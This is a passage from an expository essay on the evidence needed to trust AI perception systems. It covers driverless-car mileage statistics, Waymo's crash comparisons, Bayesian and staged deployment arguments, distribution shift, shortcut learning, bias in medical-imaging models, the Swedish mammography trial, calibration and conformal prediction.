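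The definition of a miss can matter even more than the number of scans. In the Norwegian records, the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores number about 712,000. Radiologists found 107 cancers among them, or one per 6,700 examinations, which meets the limit. Adding the 625 cancers that surfaced between screenings raises the rate to one per 970, about five times the limit.

The lower count estimates how many cancers detected by radiologists would be missed if the model replaced them. It excludes the other 625, which the radiologists also missed. The higher count measures how often a woman with a cleared scan turned out to have cancer before her next screening, although some of those tumours may not have been visible on the scan. A programme should choose which count to use before it sees the data, and it shouldn't let women mistake the lower count for the higher one.

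### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than this, the fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take over 12 years to cover that distance.

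The death rate has risen and fallen since then, and is now almost back where it was. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would give 294 million, because a fleet has to drive further to show that it matches safer human drivers. The full-year figure is the better guide, because the rate was higher in the second half of 2025 than in the first.

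Showing that a fleet is clearly safer than human drivers takes much longer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) discusses RAND's calculation that it would take 4.97 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one. Even if the cars were that safe, about 43 people would die over that distance.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. RAND puts the 2015 American rates at 78 injuries and 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles. Less than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show, at the same level of confidence, that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than this. But a low injury rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if the two rates are related in driverless cars as they are in human driving. A fleet might avoid thousands of minor collisions and still fail in a rare situation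 where failure is usually fatal.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation at the current death rate, but their test also requires that no deaths occur over that distance. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The total also combines many versions of the software.

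The company does compare its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides an independent comparison covering about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Both comparisons leave out freeways.

| Type of crash | Who compared | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
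|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Any injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

People don't report many of their crashes, while driverless-car companies had to report even slight contact, so both groups had to account for the difference. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which works against Waymo. But their study isn't fully independent of the company, because the mileage figures and the crash descriptions came from Waymo.

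The size of the estimated safety benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it adjusts for unreported crashes and partly because it gives more weight to the streets where its taxis drive most, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's cars did better than people on either benchmark, so the finding of a benefit there seems secure, though its size is uncertain. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

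Choosing the wrong unit could reverse such a comparison. Many crashes involve two vehicles, so in 2022 American drivers had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with the rate of 1.9 would make a fleet as safe as human drivers look over 70% worse.

Waymo reports seven injury crashes with pedestrians, where it would expect 93 from human drivers over the same distance. The 95% upper bound for seven events is about 13, far below 93. The smaller IIHS study found one crash with a pedestrian. Its estimate of Waymo's rate therefore ranges from 3% to 169% of the human rate, so on its own it can't rule out that Waymo's cars crash with pedestrians more often than human drivers do.

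These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's service as a whole has injured fewer people per mile than average drivers in the places where it operates. They don't give the detector's miss rate. If the detector misses somebody who then steps back onto the kerb, there is no crash and the figures don't include the miss. Good planning software, low speeds and advice from remote staff can also prevent crashes. Empty cars lower the injury rate too, since 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison involved a taxi with nobody inside. To support a claim about missed pedestrians, Waymo would have to count encounters with pedestrians, including those that didn't end in a crash.

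The human average is also a modest standard, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe", and that their results may not apply to other companies or new locations. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates for even a rough comparison.

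### What testing alone can't reach

Littlewood and Strigini describe the general problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The usual target for the most critical systems on passenger aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

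They also showed how little a clean record predicts if you have nothing else to go on. Suppose that at the start you consider every failure rate equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t ÷ (t + s).

A system that has survived t hours has only a 50% chance of surviving the next t hours. It will very probably survive a further period much shorter than t, but its record provides little evidence that it will survive a much longer one.

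Strigini thinks this applies to cars too. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message in which Strigini defends RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is how far a car has driven without an accident. Strigini adds that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same.

### Adding what the engineers already know

A company usually has other evidence, such as simulations, track tests and miles with a safety driver. Bayesian inference can combine this with the driving record. The engineers first state how plausible they find each possible death rate (the prior), then use the record to update it. But few engineers could defend a complete prior, and a convenient choice can make a car look safer than it is.

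Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, requires engineers to state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident that the death rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

For a record with no deaths, the least favourable prior is simple. Call the human death rate p, the much lower rate ε, and the engineers' starting confidence θ. The prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that the engineers' statement allows. It puts the rest just above p, where a car that is too dangerous has the best chance of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as people is then

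θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

With RAND's human rate, and ε at a hundredth of it, a company needs these distances to reach 95% confidence:

| Starting confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The 69 million miles match the figure that Zhao and colleagues compare with RAND's 275 million. The saving comes entirely from θ, the engineers' starting confidence. The method makes conservative assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it uses the engineers' value of θ without checking it, and at 95% they could skip the road test. Being 90% sure, before a car has driven alone, that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a strong claim, and accepting it without evidence means going back to trusting the car by default.

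The method also doesn't help much once people have died. Zhao and colleagues calculated the distance needed after 43 deaths and after a single death in several ways, and found it prohibitively long in every case.

### Building confidence in stages

At the start, a company needs enough confidence in its cars' safety for the next stage of deployment, not for billions of miles. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might amount to a thousand. Those tests can't support a prediction about the aircraft's whole future, but they may support one about a small fleet over six months. If nothing goes wrong, those six months provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

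Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini make a similar argument for introducing driverless cars in stages. A simple calculation shows why it can work. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that their cars will never cause a death, and assume the worst about the other 10%. The worst case is a moderate death rate, since a high one would probably have shown up already and a very low one would probably not show up in the next stage either. After a period without a death, the chance of getting through the next stage is at least:

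| Length of the next stage | Lowest chance of no death |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the miles driven so far | 99.6% |
| The same as the miles driven so far | 97.4% |
| Ten times the miles driven so far | 92.7% |

A company that expands slowly therefore takes a small risk at each stage and can stop if somebody dies, while one that multiplies its mileage by ten takes most of the original 10% risk at once.

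"Never" is an unrealistic standard for a perception model. Simple software may have no faults, but a detector that learned from examples will presumably miss somebody eventually. The argument still works if the engineers are confident of a very low death rate instead of zero, although the risk of a death then keeps growing with the distance driven. It still depends on a sound reason for their confidence at the start, because the first passengers and pedestrians face the cars before there is any driverless record.

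Each stage must also resemble the previous ones, but a growing fleet soon reaches new streets. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. In its example, engineers start with 80% confidence that a car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios, and want to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 in a new setting. They are also 90% confident that the new setting is no worse for the car than the old one, because difficult scenarios are less common there. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, their confidence is 84.4% if they have no record from the old setting, and about 89.9% if they have a record of 1,000 scenarios there without a failure. More driving in the old setting beyond that adds almost nothing, so a company that wants more confidence has to do more driving on the new streets.

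## Judging whether test results will hold in use

The rule of three assumes that the encounters in a test are like those in use. If a company tests on dry streets and then drives in the rain, 300,000 encounters without a miss are poor evidence about the miss rate in rain. Engineers call this difference between test data and the data in use a distribution shift. More testing on dry streets would only measure the dry-street miss rate more precisely. A test in the right conditions can also mislead if the model was trained on the test data or the labels are wrong.

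### Keeping the test apart from the training

A fair test needs new images that aren't closely related to the ones the network was trained on. A widely used collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. If engineers divided it at random, image by image, many patients would have X-rays in both the training set and the test set, and the network could score well partly by recognising them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* by keeping all of each NIH patient's images in the same set. For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent is to divide the recordings by drive, because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

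Training data from the internet may also include a public test and its answers. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report in *Mirage* that merely mentioning a dataset's name made leading models significantly more accurate. They take this as a sign that the models had learned the dataset's patterns, partly from leaked test questions.

A leak usually shows up as a fall in accuracy on new data, but such a fall can have other causes. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model to detect Covid on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients up to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022. By then vaccines and new variants had probably changed the patient population. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the first figure would have overestimated how well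 the model would perform on later patients.

### Checking where the labels came from

Suppose a company saves money by having a second model label the people in its recordings. The detector and the labelling model each miss 50 people in 1,000, and their errors overlap as much as those of ResNet-50 and CORnet-S did (a κ of 0.711). Both models then miss about 36 of the same people. The detector misses only about 14 of the 950 people who are labelled, so the company measures a miss rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 5%. This is a milder form of Roxanne's mistake with her fuel gauge.

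Labelling errors unrelated to a model's own errors usually make the model look worse. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on the NIH labels, which software had produced by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. When they tested it in Hanoi, where the labels were the consensus of five radiologists, its average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893. They think the rise may reflect the cleaner labels.

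Checking even a few images can expose bad labels. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used chest drain labels that came partly from another network. They looked at five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to establish an error rate, but they are enough to justify checking more. The checkers should not see the model's outputs, and their sample should include scenes where the detector and the labels agree that nobody is there, because a person missed by both would be found only in those scenes.

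For mammograms, a good reference standard combines biopsies with follow-up. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* applied a commercial AI system to 257,671 old Danish mammograms and counted a woman as healthy only if she stayed free of cancer for 24 months. Radiologists had already decided whom to recall, so the system had no influence on who got a biopsy. Once a screening service lets a model clear scans, the reference standard partly depends on the model. Women whom the model clears don't get biopsies, so the cancers it misses are found only if the service keeps following those women.

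### Moving to another hospital or city

Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then tested each one on new patients from the same source and on patients from other sources, including a group of hospitals in Indiana.

| Source of training X-rays | AUC, same source | AUC, the other large hospital | AUC, Indiana |
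|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The combined model's AUC of 0.931 is the most impressive figure and the most misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient gives an AUC of 0.861, using only the hospital's identity. A network can easily learn to identify the hospital, since one that the researchers trained to do so was right more than 99.9% of the time. Within each hospital, where this information doesn't help, the combined model's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

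To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the network did better on new patients from those two hospitals but not on patients in Indiana. The Indiana results are rough because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. A buyer can look for the same warning sign, a high score on pooled data with lower scores at each site.

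Newer work shows that cut-offs that work at one hospital can also fail at another when average AUC falls only slightly. Chapagai and colleagues tested how well two networks of different designs carried over from NIH X-rays to X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford, one network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824. But with the cut-offs that had worked at the NIH, its sensitivity to edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. It flagged about one of the 121 X-rays with edema, and the other network flagged none. Sensitivity to some other findings rose.

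An AUC can't reveal a badly placed cut-off, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. A screening programme could therefore buy a model with an excellent AUC, keep the maker's cut-off, and give the all-clear to most of the women who have cancer. The programme should choose the cut-off using some of its own past scans, then count the cancers the model misses on others.

An image classifier can be much less accurate when the setting changes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested a standard classifier that was right on 76% of ordinary test photographs but only 26% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. A larger model's accuracy fell from 86% to 52%. ObjectNet covers fewer kinds of object, so the comparison is not exact, and both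 models are old. Still, a driverless taxi company has no reason to assume that its detector's accuracy will hold up better in a new city, so it should first measure the miss rate there with human drivers at the wheel.

### Models that tie in the test

D'Amour and colleagues found that models that learned from the same data in the same way often fail differently, so a flaw in the training data is not always to blame. This supports Duede's point that networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce such networks.

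In one experiment, researchers trained ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions had the same training data and design, and differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. All ten did about equally well on the standard test, but their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Two versions had about equally accurate confidence scores on each of the four familiar camera types, but the accuracy of those scores clearly differed on the fifth.

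The effect was larger among 50 copies of the standard photograph classifier. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on pixelated ones.

A company therefore can't choose the safest version by its ordinary test score, or assume that the old detector's results apply to a retrained one. It has to test the exact version it will use, in the conditions that matter. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of "stress test" for this. Engineers can score groups within the test data separately, test on data that differ in a known way (such as images from a new camera), or alter individual images to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

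### Averages that hide a group

Suppose 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, and a detector misses 10% of them but only 0.1% of other pedestrians. Its overall miss rate is about 0.3%, which hides the fault. Setting a separate limit on the miss rate for wheelchair users can expose it, but only if the test includes enough of them. If the detector misses none of 30 wheelchair users, its true miss rate for them could still be about 10%.

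*Fairness in Autonomous Driving (2024)* reviews studies in which pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults. Some also found more misses of people with darker skin, while the results for men and women conflicted. Most of those detectors are now old. Children also look smaller to a camera, which may explain part of the gap. *Beyond Overall Accuracy (2025)* therefore examined how a pedestrian's height in the image affects the differences between groups in eight detectors. If size is the cause, a sharper camera may help, but the danger to children is the same until the company installs one.

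A model can match experts on average and still perform less evenly across patient groups. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. On 666 X-rays, it detected three conditions about as well as three radiologists, or better, but its miss rates differed more between groups than theirs did. In a large American collection, it wrongly cleared women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more often than others. In a Spanish collection, its miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

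For the label "no finding", the model tended to wrongly flag fewer healthy patients in the groups where it wrongly cleared more sick ones. A single cut-off that is too strict for some groups and too lax for others would produce this pattern, so better cut-offs might remove part of the gap.

A general-purpose model's output can also change with the patient details it is given. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. It found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups when the prompt was basic and none when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a hospital would have to test the prompt along with the model.

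### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't reliably connected to it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, so a model can find many collapsed lungs by finding drains. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which such a model had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. The patients without drains need the diagnosis most, because nobody has treated them yet.

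In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied Covid models like the one in Vandenburgh's example. As was common, they took the positive X-rays from one collection, made up largely of figures from scientific papers, and the negative ones from the NIH. The models did very well on new images from those collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

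The researchers then looked for the shortcuts using heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output. The heatmaps often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, so the researchers swapped these letters between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the networks' outputs more than swapping random patches of the same size did, which is good evidence that the networks were using the letters.

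A test at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over from one dataset to the other, so even the performance that remained on the second dataset may not have come from signs of disease. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients still gets a fair estimate of its current accuracy, but the estimate holds only while staff position patients the same way.

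Shortcuts still turn up in newer models, although the evidence is less clear-cut. Pedersen and colleagues found signs that MedCLIP, another model that learned from X-rays and reports, was using drains, but its AUCs with and without drains were close, at 0.840 and 0.812, and some of the drain labels were wrong. The risk of shortcuts also depends on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that networks could use features such as sharpness or contrast alone to separate Covid from non-Covid images in a public collection that computer scientists had put together, but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

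DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods such as heatmaps should be required for clinical use. The heatmaps in their study suggested what to test, but heatmaps are much less useful for judging single outputs. Chapagai and colleagues found that using the model's own confidence to spot errors worked almost as well as combining it with a measure of how far the heatmap concentrated on the chest.

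### Answers that hardly depend on the image

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can take the more extreme shortcut of ignoring the image. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models from 2025 six well-known visual tests with the images removed. The models kept, on average, 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and the medical tests were among the easiest to pass this way. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray test, without the images. On questions held out from training, it beat the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

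Training can produce such models because ignoring the image may cost them very little. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show this using the standard training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. Write H(A | Q) for the lowest average penalty possible for a model that sees only the question, and H(A | Q, V) for one that also sees the image. The cost of ignoring the image is

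I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

If the image always determines the answer, the last term is zero. Ignoring the image then raises the loss by 0.69 when the answer is "yes" half the time, but by only 0.20 when it is "yes" 95% of the time. The usual training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so they don't train the model to output "can't answer".

Driving models have the same weakness. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), many models lost little or no accuracy when the researchers replaced the road scenes with black images, perhaps because "going ahead" is so often the right answer. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six fairly small open models on yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather. The best were right 76–78% of the time. When the researchers added fog, rain or snow to a clear scene, the models changed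 between 13% and 39% of their answers. Some answers shouldn't depend on the weather, so these percentages aren't failure rates. But the model that changed the fewest answers was also right only 37% of the time in clear weather, and it tended to answer "yes" whether or not a precaution was needed.

Their results also show that models with the same overall score can differ in ways that matter for safety. PaliGemma and SmolVLM were both right 66.7% of the time. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no", whereas SmolVLM was right on 86% of the "no" questions and only 44% of the "yes" questions. If the question is whether there is a hazard, SmolVLM is much more dangerous because it misses more of the hazards that are there.

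Test results for one model are a poor guide to how another will perform. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models, some built for driving, and found that the effect of degraded images varied with the model, the dataset and the type of camera input.

Engineers can check whether a model's score depends on the image by repeating the test with blank images and with images of other scenes or patients. If the score barely falls, the test did not measure vision. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. The models answered between 45% and 88% of such images as if they were valid before this training, and between 3% and 18% after it. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made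 models refuse some valid images. Four runs of the same model, differing only in their random numbers, refused between 3.5% and 25% of them, which is another example of underspecification.

A dedicated pedestrian detector takes no question as input, so its output can't be based on a question's wording. The detector can still be biased toward the most common answer, like the program that printed "normal" for every woman.

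### What each kind of study can support

Evidence for a medical model usually comes from four kinds of study, listed here from weakest to strongest evidence that using the model helps patients.

| Design | What the researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the model on old scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data | Shortcuts and local cut-offs can look like skill |
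| Outside validation | Run it on old scans from other hospitals | Nobody acts on the outputs |
| Reader study | Ask radiologists to read a chosen set of scans, with or without the model | The scans and the working conditions are artificial |
| Randomized trial | Assign patients by lot to care with or without the model, and follow them | The result applies to the whole procedure, not to the model alone |

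Reader studies can overstate a model's advantage over radiologists. *ESR Essentials* cites a review of 16 studies in which AI had an AUC of 0.87 on ordinary mammograms in reader studies, against 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening, the two were about equal. One likely reason is that a test set usually contains far more cancers than radiologists see in a normal working day, and radiologists in a reader study know that no patient depends on their answer.

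The ranking of evidence changes if no radiologist will read the mammograms. An outside validation on every woman screened over several years, with full follow-up, is then better evidence than a reader study, because it measures how the model performs on its own with a realistic mix of women.

### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, the Swedish trial. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to an arrangement in which software sorted scans for one or two radiologists to read and helped them detect cancers.

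The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did. ecancer reported that AI "reduces" these cancers by 12%, but the trial did not establish a reduction. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, but the researchers present this difference only as descriptive.

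The evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers is firmer. In the trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

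This is evidence about radiologists and software together, and it reveals little about the software alone. In an invented example, the software rates 20 women with cancer as low-risk, and the single radiologist who reads each scan finds 14 of the cancers. The trial would record six misses, but a screening programme that cleared low-risk scans unread would miss all 20. If different software rated only six women with cancer as low-risk and the radiologist found none of their cancers, the trial result would be the same, but that software would be far safer on its own.

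*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports the scores that software gave to 1,254 cancers in a sample of 13,896 old examinations. The software gave its lowest score to about 22% of the examinations, which included 26 of the cancers. Radiologists had found three of those at screening, and the other 23 were interval cancers. This result is encouraging for a programme that clears only the lowest-scoring scans, but the test was retrospective. A direct trial would randomly assign women with the lowest scores to have their scans read by a radiologist or not, then count the cancers in both groups over the following years.

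Even the Swedish result depends on the checks described earlier. The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022. A programme elsewhere that buys the latest version of the software would screen different women on different scanners, using a model that may behave differently from the one in the trial.

### Simulators and test tracks

A taxi company can't run an experiment in which its cars fail to detect randomly chosen pedestrians, so it uses simulators and closed tracks to study dangerous situations. In a simulator, engineers can have a simulated child step out from behind a parked van thousands of times, varying her speed, her clothes and the light. A track test uses a real car and real sensors, usually with a dummy in place of the child.

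A simulator contains only what its designers thought to include. If every simulated pedestrian had used a crosswalk, the simulation would not have revealed that the Uber car couldn't recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks. Thousands of versions of one scene also aren't thousands of independent encounters, since a detector that fails in one version may well fail in most of them.

Artificial images are themselves a distribution shift. Gangisetty and colleagues created fog and rain with software that imitates the physics and snow with an image generator, and a model may respond differently to real weather. Success with one artificial effect also doesn't guarantee success with another. When D'Amour and colleagues compared their 50 copies of one classifier, the copies that performed best on one simulated corruption were not reliably the best on others. A company can check how far to trust its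 simulator by recreating scenes that its cars have already recorded and comparing the detector's outputs on the two versions. If the detector finds people in the simulated scenes whom it missed in the real ones, the simulated scenes are too easy.

Track tests avoid most of the problems with artificial images but are slow and expensive. Two hundred runs without a miss give an upper bound of 1.5% on the miss rate, while the target is one in 100,000. That bound applies only to the situations tested on the track. A dummy on an empty track is also easier to detect than a person in a crowd at dusk.

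Both methods are therefore much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. The company learns something important from a single run in which the detector misses the dummy, but even if the detector never misses it, the company still has to measure the miss rate on real streets.

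## Accepting or refusing a single output in use

A detector that passes every test can still miss a person in use. Suppose it misses one person in 100,000 in the conditions the company tested, but half of all people in thick smoke, and that one encounter in 1,000 happens in thick smoke. Its overall miss rate is then about one in 2,000. If a smoke monitor stops the car in 90% of the smoky encounters, the miss rate falls to about one in 17,000, and if it stops the car in 99% of them, to about one in 67,000.

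Once a company has good evidence that its detector is reliable, it can reasonably accept each "no person ahead" output unless there is a defeater, such as smoke. It has little alternative, since the detector reports many times a second. But accepting outputs by default protects people only from defeaters that the car's monitors register, so those monitors also need testing, as Steup's self-monitoring gauge did.

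### Does 90% confidence mean right 90% of the time?

The model's own confidence score is the easiest warning sign to obtain. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a detector is calibrated if its scores match its chance of being correct, so that about 80% of outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. To check this, engineers group outputs by score and measure the gap between each group's average score and the share that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 outputs have an average score of 0.9 and 90% of them are right, while 400 have an average score of 0.7 and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

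The usual fix is temperature scaling, which Schäfers and colleagues use. It divides the raw scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, the raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a top score of 0.74 instead of 0.94. Engineers choose the T that makes the resulting scores fit a set of labelled images. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so it doesn't correct any wrong answers.

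A well-calibrated model can still be useless. On a street where 1% of scenes contain a person, a program that reports a 1% chance of a person for every scene is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't distinguish scenes with a person from scenes without one.

Detectors have a worse problem, because a detector that draws no box around a person gives no score to check. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. One of them, YOLO11m, had an expected calibration error of 0.021 on clear scenes and 0.014 at night, so its calibration looked slightly better at night. But it found 55% of the people in the clear scenes and only 36% at night. A commercial detector should do better, since it would have night images to learn from, but a company that watched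 only the calibration error would have missed this drop.

Calibration also tends to worsen when conditions change. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration helped in familiar conditions and under mild distortion, but could make calibration worse under severe distortion. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), temperature scaling left the ECE on cloudy satellite images almost unchanged, moving it from 0.400 to 0.403. The constant T came from clear images, so it contained no information about clouds.

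*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of run-time monitors, concludes that raw confidence scores can't serve as failure detectors, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. A high score is therefore only weak grounds for accepting an output, though a low score is still a good reason for caution.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a guarantee, however good or bad the model is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual method. It computes a score for each of a set of labelled cases that were not used in training. The score is high when the model is badly wrong, and can be, for example, 1 minus the softmax value of the correct label. The method then sorts these scores and chooses a cut-off. For a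 new image, it outputs the set of all labels whose scores are no higher than the cut-off, such as "normal" alone, or "normal" and "cancer" together.

With n cases and an error target of α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For 999 cases and a target of 1%, that is 1,000 × 0.99, or the 990th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores. It has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds even if the model is bad, though the sets will then be large and uninformative.

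The 99% is an average over women and over possible sets of calibration cases. A programme that draws 999 such cases has a 90% chance of a true error rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%.

In the mammogram case, the 99% guarantee is an average over all women, so it can hold even if the programme misses every cancer. If six women in a thousand have cancer, about six of the 999 calibration cases are cancers. Suppose the model is badly wrong about all six, so that they have the six highest scores. The 990th smallest score still belongs to a healthy woman, and the sets can leave out "cancer" for every woman who has it.

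*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports a milder version of this in photographs of skin. The sets met the overall target for including the correct label, but exceeded it for harmless moles and fell short of it for melanoma. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for several clinically important groups of patients.

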